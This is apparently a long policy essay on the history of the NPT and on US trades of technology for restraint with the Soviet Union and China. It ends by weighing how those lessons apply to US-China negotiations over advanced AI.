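The Multilateral Force was a proposed fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with mixed crews from several NATO countries. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. Supporters in the State Department hoped that a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb and help unite Europe.

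The Soviet government, whose country had fought Germany twice in living memory, saw the plan as giving German sailors access to nuclear weapons. In April 1963 Rusk was proposing a joint declaration against transferring such weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin* records Dobrynin's reply that the United States was itself beginning to spread them. Khrushchev's successors declared the force incompatible with any non-proliferation treaty. Each side published a draft treaty in 1965, and the drafts differed on this point.

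McDonnell traces how the proposed force was abandoned. Johnson had supported it largely because he thought Kennedy and Congress wanted it, and he lost interest when he learned otherwise. In May 1965 McNamara suggested an alternative, a committee in which allied defence ministers could discuss nuclear planning without owning or operating anything. The committee, which became NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, first met that November. By then the West Germans no longer really expected to get the fleet.

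The Soviet Union at first attacked the committee too. But in June 1966 Dobrynin indicated that his government could accept allied consultation and the American nuclear weapons already in West Germany if the United States gave up the fleet.

Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tried to turn this into treaty language at the United Nations in September 1966. Both governments' records of their talks are now public and largely agree. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 September, Rusk said he opposed the spread of nuclear weapons as a matter of "quite harsh and selfish American policy". He thought the two countries agreed on 99 percent of the problem, since neither would transfer nuclear weapons, help another country make them, or let anyone else decide to fire its own weapons.

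Gromyko kept objecting to a gap in the American drafts. They banned transfers through an alliance to a country such as West Germany, but he also wanted to ban transfers to the alliance itself. Otherwise, NATO could own nuclear weapons collectively, and West Germany would have access to them as a member. At one point he used three teacups to explain the difference between the two kinds of transfer.

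The Soviet record, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, includes a remark that Rusk had asked to keep off the record two days earlier. He told Gromyko that the United States and NATO had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow wanted. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, said that Gromyko's wording was compatible with American law but politically difficult, because an explicit ban on arming alliances would "rub salt in the wound" for the allies who had wanted the fleet.

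Foster suggested a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which would cover an alliance without naming one. Gromyko objected that this might forbid a country from transferring weapons to itself. But the two governments kept the phrase in the text they agreed on in November 1966, and it is still in Article I of the NPT.

The Americans had in effect given up the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviets had accepted American bombs on West German soil as long as Americans controlled them. The treaty mentions neither concession. McDonnell thinks this exchange succeeded partly because it did not change the balance between the superpowers. It also needed no inspectors, since NATO could not have built and crewed such a fleet in secret.

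### From the joint text to signature

The two governments now had to win over other countries, and inspections became a problem again, this time over who would inspect those countries. The six members of the European Community already ran their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want to replace it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna. Moscow did not want West Germany to be inspected only by its own partners.

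On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. They filled it in the following January. Countries could make their inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could continue under the agency's supervision.

States without nuclear weapons objected that they would have to open their nuclear industries to inspectors while the nuclear powers would not. They feared that inspections would expose their commercial secrets. They also wanted guaranteed access to nuclear technology and some promise of disarmament in return. In December 1967, Johnson responded by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants. The superpowers also moved disarmament from the treaty's non-binding preamble into its own article.

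The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. American troops were then fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow helped to supply, but Gromyko had told Johnson and Rusk in 1966 that his government would pursue the treaty in spite of Vietnam. The NPT came into force in March 1970.

### Who promised what

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main promises are in five articles, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* prints in full.

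| Article | Who promises | What they promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or help other states to make them | No inspectors |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | The IAEA, under Article III |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept IAEA inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities | The IAEA |
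| III | All members | To export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only if the IAEA can inspect its use | The IAEA, in the receiving country |
| IV | All members, especially the technically advanced | To share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible | Nobody |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Nobody, and there is no deadline |

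The bargain favored the nuclear powers. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and let inspectors verify that they hadn't. The nuclear powers mainly promised not to give their weapons to others, which they had no wish to do anyway. To win other countries' consent, they also promised to share technology and to disarm, but nobody could easily prove that they had broken those promises. Robichaud notes that the superpowers had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

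The inspections were also weak at first. The IAEA checked only the nuclear material and facilities that each country declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member in good standing, had run a secret weapons programme. Robichaud calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". In his account, it became effective only after India's nuclear test of 1974, when exporting countries tightened their controls and both superpowers put more pressure on their allies.

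France and China refused to join the treaty until 1992, although it would have let both keep their weapons. Beijing denounced it as a plot by the superpowers to preserve their monopoly. The superpowers could do without them because the treaty was aimed at countries that did not yet have the bomb.

### Two rivals against third parties

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the Chinese accusation was partly correct. They try to combine two older explanations of the treaty. The first is that it was a grand bargain in which most states voluntarily gave up the bomb in return for technology, the promise of disarmament and the same restraint from their neighbours. The second is that it was a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else.

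Neither explanation works alone. A voluntary bargain cannot stop a country that wants the bomb regardless, and one such country might frighten its neighbours into following. But the superpowers did not have the resources to coerce the whole world. Coe and Vaynman use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to show how the two fit together. If most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and expect others to comply, they comply too, which leaves few enough states for the superpowers to coerce.

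Each superpower also needed the other's help. If Washington alone had punished its allies for seeking the bomb, Moscow could have courted those allies or armed its own. By acting together, the superpowers shared the burden and removed that risk. According to Elisabeth Roehrlich's review in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), introduced by Thomas Maddux, Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted to the detriment of particular countries.

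In the 1950s the superpowers still saw advantages in arming selected allies. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 but broke the promise two years later. The United States changed its law in 1958 to help Britain. Coe and Vaynman think both governments changed their minds after seeing how allies with nuclear weapons behaved. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, and China became openly hostile to Moscow. Coe and Vaynman also examined how the superpowers treated countries that stayed out of the NPT or broke it, and found the pattern their theory predicts. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the number of nuclear states, which earlier studies had not found.

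The diplomatic records support the word "collusion". Rusk asked Gromyko to keep their exchange confidential because he had not yet discussed it with America's allies. He expected both superpowers to have trouble with their allies but wanted to reach a US-Soviet agreement first. In October, Rusk told the US ambassador to NATO that the Soviets should find a common interest in a treaty with "two self-denying provisions" (Cleveland, 1966, *Notes on Washington Trip*). Under these provisions, nuclear powers would not transfer their weapons or give up control of them.

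The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the explanation of the timing in his contribution to the same forum. He agrees that the superpowers colluded once they had settled Article I. But he thinks they started because the Soviet Union had gained the ability to strike the United States, which made it too dangerous for Washington to keep sharing nuclear weapons with allies. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, not China.

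The two governments also enforced the treaty selectively. Nuti cites Balazs Szalontai's finding that a Soviet diplomat described the treaty as "directed against" West Germany and thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. The United States similarly tolerated Israel's weapons, and later Pakistan's when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The superpowers therefore did not share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to every country, and their common interest was strongest where neither wanted a particular country to have them.

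### Fear, exclusion and concessions

The Cuban Missile Crisis clearly led to the hotline and probably helped the test ban, but evidence that it influenced the NPT is harder to find. Neither government's record of the September 1966 talks mentions Cuba. Rusk and Gromyko talked about West Germany, India and Japan, and Rusk worried about countries in their "seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". Still, diplomats may not mention a fear they both take for granted, and Nuti argues that both governments learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba to keep tight control of nuclear weapons.

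Fear of nuclear war had also been present when earlier talks failed. McDonnell finds that it did not seem to influence the leaders in 1955, when Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, or during the test pause of 1958 to 1961. He gives more weight to the Chinese test, which made both governments fear a chain of new nuclear states. That fear did not produce a treaty by itself either. The two governments took two more years to agree on Article I, and they also had to resolve the issue of the NATO fleet.

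The superpowers found it easier to agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries than on limiting their own. In 1963 they failed to agree on a complete test ban, which would have restricted their own weapons. The NPT did not require either of them to give up any warheads. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control more generally to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

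Concessions also mattered, though each concerned the nuclear weapons under discussion and required little sacrifice. Kennedy gave up missiles in Turkey to remove missiles from Cuba. In 1963 the Americans dropped their demand for inspections when both sides settled for a narrower ban. In 1966 Johnson gave up a fleet he no longer wanted, and Moscow stopped objecting to weapons that were already in place. The NPT offered technology to the countries that were giving up the bomb, but in the September 1966 records, neither superpower offers the other any trade or technology in return for its signature.

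## Has the United States traded technology for restraint before?

The United States has tried to trade technology for restraint, first with the Soviet Union and later with China, although the superpowers made no such trade with each other for the NPT. The main bargain with Moscow collapsed before it took effect. China kept its 1997 promise to end nuclear aid to Iran, but its promises about missiles led to repeated disputes.

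### The technology embargo

The chip controls have a Cold War precedent. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, partly to avoid supplying potential enemies with the means to make war, according to the National Academies. The same year, the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered items with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telephone systems and metalworking machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) explains that CoCom remained a gentlemen's agreement because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the bloc. Its members dissolved it in 1994.

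China at first faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union. After it entered the Korean War, the United States led the creation of a separate committee, ChinCom, which became part of CoCom in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*

Relief from an embargo is worth something only if the embargo works, and historians are unsure how well this one worked. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Defense Department, that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. A few years later the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that the embargo mattered less than the inefficiency of the Soviet economy, which made poor use of the Western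 technology it obtained. They don't expect China to have that problem.

### The 1972 trade agreement

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to use trade to influence Soviet behaviour. Under their policy of linkage, a concession on one issue depended on the other side's conduct on another. The Congressional Research Service (1973) dated the link between diplomacy and economics to Nixon's May 1972 summit in Moscow with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

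The two governments signed a trade agreement that year. Moscow wanted American credits and "most favored nation" status, which would subject its exports to the same tariffs as exports from most other countries. In return, Nixon and Kissinger hoped for Soviet cooperation on political questions, but the agreement did not state this explicitly.

Congress then added its own condition. In 1972 the Soviet government responded to a sharp rise in the number of Jews trying to emigrate by imposing a very high exit tax on educated people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment to withhold the trade benefits unless the Soviet Union let more people leave. Kissinger had to bargain with both Jackson and Moscow, and reached an informal agreement on the terms in October 1974, according to the State Department.

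President Gerald Ford signed the new trade law on 3 January 1975. His officials contacted Moscow about exchanging the written notices that would bring the 1972 agreement into force, according to a statement in the Ford Library (1975). The Soviet government instead repudiated the agreement, surprising leading members of Congress, JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975) reported.

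Jackson kept defending the link between trade and emigration. According to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*, he argued that "genuine detente requires freer movement of peoples and ideas", though he said he still supported more trade. His aim was worthy, but Moscow had negotiated one set of terms with the White House and then received another from Congress. The new condition also concerned how the Soviet Union treated its own citizens, which made it humiliating to accept in public.

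### The grinding machines

Individual sales of technology needed only an export licence, so they could go ahead without the trade agreement. The Nixon administration approved several sales in 1972. The most controversial was of American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings. Missile guidance systems need very precise bearings, and the Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961.

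Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reconstructed the decision in *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983). Just before Nixon's trip to Moscow, a committee from several departments unanimously recommended refusing the licences, but the White House did not adopt the recommendation. After Nixon returned, officials reconsidered on the grounds that the Soviet Union could buy equivalent machines elsewhere. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department dropped its objection, and the committee reversed itself without much discussion. The licences received final approval four months after the committee had recommended refusing them.

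Critics including the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly thought the sale had helped Soviet missiles. Her *Exporting U.S. Technology* put the number of machines at 164 and called the bearings essential for guiding intercontinental missiles. GAO partly supported the critics, finding that officials knew the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. But it did not try to measure any improvement in the missiles. If the Swiss would have sold equivalent machines anyway, the American sale may have changed little.

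One weakness of the Swiss argument is that nobody in Washington addressed whether Switzerland could be persuaded not to sell. Nixon's stated policy also ruled out using foreign competition to justify a sale that would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons.

GAO recorded no Soviet promise in return for the machines, or for other licences from that year, including one for advanced milling machines for the Kama River truck plant. In March 1972 Nixon dropped American objections to another country's sale of integrated circuit technology to Poland for televisions and calculators, although the Defense and Commerce departments opposed it. When an American team later toured Polish factories, its hosts would not let it see much of the equipment. If these sales were meant to secure restraint, Washington had no written terms to enforce and, in Poland, no good way to check how the technology was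 being used.

### After the invasion of Afghanistan

In January 1980, President Jimmy Carter suspended licences for exports to the Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan. A case in GAO's report shows how much an exporter can take back. In mid-1978, the government had let an American company send the Soviet Union instructions for making and applying advanced metal coatings. The Defense Department had at first opposed this because the US Air Force used the company's coatings in its jet engines. By the time of the suspension, the company had handed over all the technical data and given some of the training, but most of the equipment was still in the United States.

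GAO found that officials revoked the licences using essentially the same information about the coatings that they had used to approve them. Relations with Moscow had changed in the meantime. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Washington also had less trade to withdraw than Nixon and Kissinger had intended, because the 1972 agreement had never come into force.

### Technology for a partner against Moscow

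From 1981, the CoCom countries let China buy more advanced technology than they let the Soviet Union buy, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. British officials called this preference the "Green Line".

The sales were part of a broader understanding between the United States and China. Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which is based on interviews with officials in both countries, describes a "grand bargain" in which the two set aside disputes over trade, security and human rights to work together against the Soviet Union. China needed little inducement, since it also feared the Soviet Union.

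The United States and CoCom stopped loosening their rules for China in June 1989, after the Chinese army crushed the protests in and around Tiananmen Square. Washington suspended arms sales, military exchanges and export licences for satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The Soviet Union then collapsed, which removed the original reason for favouring China. By 1992 the Americans were proposing to treat the former Soviet republics better than China, according to a briefing by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1992). China lost its privileged access for reasons unrelated to how it had used the technology.

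### Missile sanctions and missile promises

In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping's government cut military spending and told China's arms factories to earn their own money. Several began selling ballistic missiles abroad. The United States wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement in which mostly Western countries restrict exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them.

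Medeiros gives the most detailed account of what followed. In June 1991 Washington blocked exports to China of fast computers and of American satellites due to be launched on Chinese rockets. It would lift these sanctions only if China publicly promised to follow the MTCR. Deng wanted better relations with the United States to restart his economic reforms, and China made the promise that November. It also cancelled a missile sale to Syria, though it had already received a down payment. The United States lifted the sanctions in early 1992.

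That September President George H. W. Bush, who was well behind in his re-election campaign, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. He announced it at the Texas factory that made them. Beijing thought the sale violated a 1982 agreement in which the United States had promised to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. In November China shipped 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Medeiros thinks the shipment was probably retaliation.

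China denied the shipment. It could also argue that its promise didn't cover the M-11, because the missile's advertised range was only 290 kilometres. But that range was for an 800-kilogram payload, and a missile can fly further with a lighter one.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned ten Chinese organizations over missile transfers to Pakistan. The CIA believed that complete missiles had reached Pakistan, while the State Department thought the intelligence proved only a transfer of components. China refused to negotiate until Clinton approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial satellites from missile sanctions. These concessions restarted the talks but did not produce an agreement. The talks moved quickly only after June 1994, when Clinton stopped making China's normal trade status depend on its human rights record, a condition much like Jackson's.

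In October 1994 the United States agreed to lift the sanctions, and China promised not to export any missile, including the M-11, that was "inherently capable" of exceeding the MTCR limits, whatever its advertised range. China then stopped exporting complete missiles of that class, but its companies kept selling parts, machinery and expertise. In 1995 Chinese officials said for the first time that their promise did not cover the MTCR's list of controlled equipment. China reportedly gave Pakistan the plans and much of the equipment for a factory to build its own version of the M-11, which could be worth more to Pakistan than another shipment of missiles.

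Chinese officials also thought the MTCR was unfair. Other countries had written it without them, and it restricted missiles, one of the few weapons China could sell competitively. The United States meanwhile exported strike aircraft, which the Chinese considered better than missiles at delivering the same warheads.

### Nuclear trade and Iran

Nuclear exports went much better. In 1985 the two countries signed an agreement to let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China, but Washington had never put it into effect. During the 1997 negotiations, Washington asked China to adopt detailed controls on nuclear exports and to end nearly all nuclear cooperation with Iran.

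The second demand was the hardest for Beijing, which regarded its nuclear projects in Iran as legal. Iran belonged to the NPT, and Article IV of the treaty encourages peaceful nuclear trade. China nevertheless agreed, at President Jiang Zemin's summit with Clinton in October 1997, to cancel the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. The plant worried the Americans most because they saw it as crucial to an Iranian weapons effort. Foreign minister Qian Qichen assured them in writing that China would finish two small projects that Washington considered harmless and then stop its nuclear work in Iran.

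China also published export regulations, with penalties for violators, and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. In its regular reports to Congress from 1997 to 2001, the CIA found that China was keeping its promise on Iran. This is fairly strong evidence, because the CIA criticized China's missile exports in the same reports.

The United States kept its side too, and the cooperation agreement took effect in 1998. But American technology does not seem to have persuaded Beijing. China had scaled back its plans for nuclear power and was already struggling to integrate French, Canadian and Russian reactors. By 2002 it had not bought any American ones. Medeiros concludes that Jiang wanted a successful summit, which was the first state visit by a Chinese leader in twelve years, and that the nuclear agreement was one of the few big achievements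 available for it. Clinton also assured Jiang privately that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, and said so publicly in China the next year.

### The satellite deal of November 2000

In 1998 Washington sought a similar promise on missiles. It offered to support Chinese membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime, raise the number of American satellites that China could launch and waive the Tiananmen sanctions on satellites. In return, China would have had to control its missile-related exports and stop helping a list of foreign missile programmes. Each launch earned China between $15 million and $30 million, but Beijing turned the offer down in April. Medeiros thinks the Americans misjudged the problem by offering commercial benefits when the Chinese were chiefly angry about arms sales to Taiwan.

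Some senators suspected that the administration was too eager to keep the launches going. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing that year on whether the administration had deliberately avoided imposing missile sanctions required by law. There were also charges that American companies had given away secrets in 1996 while helping China find out why one of its rockets had exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*.

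Relations worsened in 1999, when NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and China suspended talks on non-proliferation. Chinese companies had been giving Pakistan's missile programme more help since late 1998.

The next deal, on 21 November 2000, is the clearest example of a direct exchange. China declared that it did not intend to help any country, "in any way", to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It promised to publish a full list of controlled missile technology "at an early date" and to require licences for exporting anything on it. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher then said that, "in exchange", the United States would waive sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. It would also resume licensing satellites for launch in China, which it had suspended that February. Both statements appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile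 Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000).

The waiver did not cover future transfers. In *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, Scoblic (2000) reported that American officials were encouraged but cautious. One said the proof would be how China implemented the promise.

The deal led to a public dispute in less than ten months. Arms Control Today reported that Washington sanctioned a Chinese company in September 2001 for selling missile components to Pakistan, a sale Washington considered a breach of the pledge. Washington also stopped processing satellite licences again.

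Part of the disagreement was about what China had promised. Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted Beijing to deal with missile contracts signed before November 2000, according to Arms Control Today (2001). The Chinese statement did not mention existing contracts. The sanctioned company was also privately owned, so a shipment could have reflected weak enforcement as easily as a government decision.

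China finally published its missile export controls in August 2002, while the American sanctions were still in force (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). American concerns about Chinese companies continued, and a decade later *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2012) still named Pakistan among the reported recipients of Chinese technology.

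### When did the trades work?

The table compares the main exchanges. It includes the licences for Soviet buyers because they were part of détente, although the United States got no specific promise in return.

| Exchange | What Washington offered | What it wanted | Did both sides deliver? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet trade agreement, 1972 | Lower tariffs and credits | Political cooperation, then freer emigration | No, it never took effect | Congress's condition and Moscow's refusal |
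| Licences for Soviet buyers, 1972–79 | Grinding machines, machine tools, coatings | Nothing specific | The United States mostly did | The invasion of Afghanistan |
| CoCom's preference for China, 1981–89 | Better technology than Moscow could buy | A partner against Moscow | Broadly, yes | Tiananmen, then the Soviet collapse |
| First missile promise, 1991–92 | An end to sanctions | Respect for the MTCR limits | Washington did; China dropped one sale but made another | The F-16 sale and the M-11 shipment |
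| Second missile promise, 1994 | An end to sanctions | No exports of complete missiles | Yes, but China kept exporting parts and know-how | Disputes over what the promise covered |
| Nuclear exports and Iran, 1997–98 | Civil nuclear trade | An end to nuclear aid to Iran | Yes | Still in force in 2001 |
| Third missile promise, 2000 | Satellite licences and a sanctions waiver | No missile aid and published controls | Washington did at first; China published late, and shipments continued | New American sanctions in 2001 |

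China's nuclear promise survived the crisis of 1999, when its restraint on missiles was breaking down. Medeiros attributes most of the difference to what Chinese officials already believed. During the 1990s they had come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China, which joined the NPT in 1992, but few felt the same about missiles. He finds that American pressure usually sped up or widened changes that had already begun in China, and that the promises it obtained where no such change had begun tended not to last. *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his later book of that name, says American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role".

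The nuclear promise was also easier to define and check. China named the projects it would cancel, and a power reactor in Iran would have been hard to build in secret. The missile promises depended on arguments about range, payload and lists of components, and a crate of machine parts is much easier to hide than a reactor.

Both sides let other disputes interfere with these bargains. Jackson's amendment brought emigration into a trade agreement, and Bush sold fighters to Taiwan less than a year after China's first missile promise. China used missile exports to show displeasure with American policy. An American negotiator could therefore offer the right technology and still lose the agreement over an unrelated dispute.

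The form of the concession also mattered. Washington could stop licensing satellites whenever it objected to Chinese exports, and it did so in 2000 and 2001. China made its third promise during one of these suspensions and published its controls during the other. The timing may be a coincidence, since Beijing had other reasons to want better relations, but it suggests that a benefit Washington has to renew gives it more influence than one it hands over at the start. By contrast, Washington could not take back the instructions for the metal coatings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

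None of these cases matches Mallaby's proposal exactly. In 1991, 1994 and 2000, the United States mainly offered to lift or waive penalties for the same missile exports that it wanted China to stop. It imposed the chip controls to slow China's progress in AI, so it would give up more by lifting them than it did by waiving a penalty. The 1997 agreement is closer, because Washington offered China new access to technology in return for restraint towards a third country. But China cared little about American reactors, and it had already accepted most of what it promised.

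## How far does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI?

Mallaby, McGuire and the historian Niall Ferguson all compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they draw different lessons. Mallaby concludes that rivals can move from confrontation to cooperation within a few years, while McGuire thinks they need a shared scare first and that China has never had one. Ferguson thinks the present resembles the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, and he wants Washington and Beijing to make peace before a crisis rather than after one.

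### From Cuba to the NPT in six years

Mallaby has the dates right, but the superpowers did not turn from confrontation to cooperation in the years between. They had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and in 1961 both voted for the resolution that outlined the NPT. They were still enemies in 1968, when they backed opposite sides in Vietnam. The history supports a slightly different claim, that two governments can work together to stop a weapon from spreading without first becoming friends. This claim suits Mallaby's proposal at least as well.

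Chinese officials may not find the precedent attractive. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, recounts an exchange in Beijing in which the columnist mentioned US-Soviet nuclear coordination and a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, describes the same attitude among Chinese military strategists, who call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

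China was also an outsider to the original bargain. In 1964 American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme with Soviet help, and Beijing later denounced the NPT as a superpower plot. Mallaby's proposal would make China one of the two privileged powers, which is a much better position, but Chinese leaders have little reason to remember the 1960s as a model of cooperation.

### Does agreement need a shared fright?

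McGuire wrote that article shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. He writes that their nuclear negotiations had produced "zero substantive results" before the crisis, but that within nine months of it they had agreed to the hotline and the test ban.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contradicts the first part of this. *The Washington Summit*, a Los Angeles Times list of nuclear arms control agreements, begins with it. Musto (2019) explains in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* that the United States led the negotiations partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons on the continent. The treaty created the world's first zone free of nuclear weapons and gave American inspectors a right of access. According to the Federation of American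 Scientists, they visited Soviet stations on each of their seven inspections between 1971 and 1989.

McGuire could reply that twelve countries negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and that neither superpower gave up anything it had. The Eisenhower administration liked Antarctica partly because it was so isolated that an agreement there seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks. Latin American diplomats, who later banned nuclear weapons from a populated region, dismissed it as a treaty for a land "of eternal snow". But Musto reports that some diplomats and journalists credited the treaty with building the confidence that led to the test ban and the NPT. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also contains some of its language almost word for word.

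A narrower version of McGuire's claim holds up. Before 1962, the superpowers had agreed to no restrictions on their own weapons programmes at home, apart from an unwritten pause in testing that broke down. They could still agree without being frightened into it when restraint meant giving up almost nothing. The 2024 US-China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons was similar, and McGuire himself doubts that the two governments would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

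A nuclear scare does not always lead a country to join a non-proliferation agreement. Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike on China during a border conflict in 1969, yet China stayed out of the NPT for another 23 years. In the Council on Foreign Relations episode, Mallaby accepted that China lacks the "muscle memory" of Hiroshima and Cuba. Its formative disasters in that period were famine and the Cultural Revolution, and technology later helped make it rich, so people there instinctively like technology. But the conversations about AI safety on his trip suggested to him that people were still open-minded despite this history.

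#### Waiting for an AI crisis

If McGuire is right about fear, the United States could keep its present policy and wait for an AI "Cuban Missile Crisis" to change Beijing's priorities. He rejects this option because it would make American security depend on a disaster severe enough to have that effect. He prefers maximum pressure through tighter chip controls.

Another reason not to wait is that an AI crisis could be much harder to understand and resolve than the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba, and removing them could end the crisis. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to shut down American banks, Washington might blame Beijing, and the two governments would have to investigate together while trust between them was especially low.

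Anthropic's Mythos model has already slightly alarmed the US and Chinese governments. They agreed to set up an incident channel less than six months after Anthropic announced the model, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on the hotline. A demonstration of the danger may therefore be enough to get governments to talk, but so far it has not led them to restrict any model.

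### An American monopoly, again?

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, also starts with Mythos. Ferguson compares its arrival with the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In June he expected the United States to have such a model at least six months before China did. President Truman used the atomic monopoly with restraint, but Ferguson doubts that Xi expects the same from an administration whose stated aim is "global AI dominance".

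China might therefore act before the United States could use its lead in a cyberattack. The obvious move would be to take control of Taiwan's chip factories, above all TSMC's. Ferguson borrows a scenario from the scholar Eyck Freymann in which China does this without an invasion or blockade, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Washington then has to decide whether to fight over that claim. Ferguson calls this the "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" and thinks it is much closer than most experts assume.

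The comparison with 1945 has two large flaws. First, the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, while China already has models that trail the American ones by months. Second, China has nuclear weapons, which give Xi a protection against American attack that Stalin lacked in 1945. In the RAND Corporation collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI as capable as humans at most tasks would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival.

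But leaders act on their fears, even mistaken ones. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Ferguson's crisis had not happened when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen that November. But six months without it is weak evidence that it won't happen, especially since American companies keep developing new models and renewing the lead that Ferguson thinks frightens Beijing.

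#### What Ferguson's détente would contain

Ferguson wants an agreement that binds the American AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals and adversaries are sure to use them. He also wants an agreement that extends arms control between the United States and China to AI, and thinks the two countries should use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to create a non-proliferation regime for models as powerful as Mythos.

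Ferguson does not turn these aims into specific terms, such as who would inspect what, which tests would identify a model as dangerous, or whether the United States should relax its chip controls. He spends most of the paper's last part warning about how people used nuclear physics, noting that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors. He also doubts that Trump is a skilled enough negotiator.

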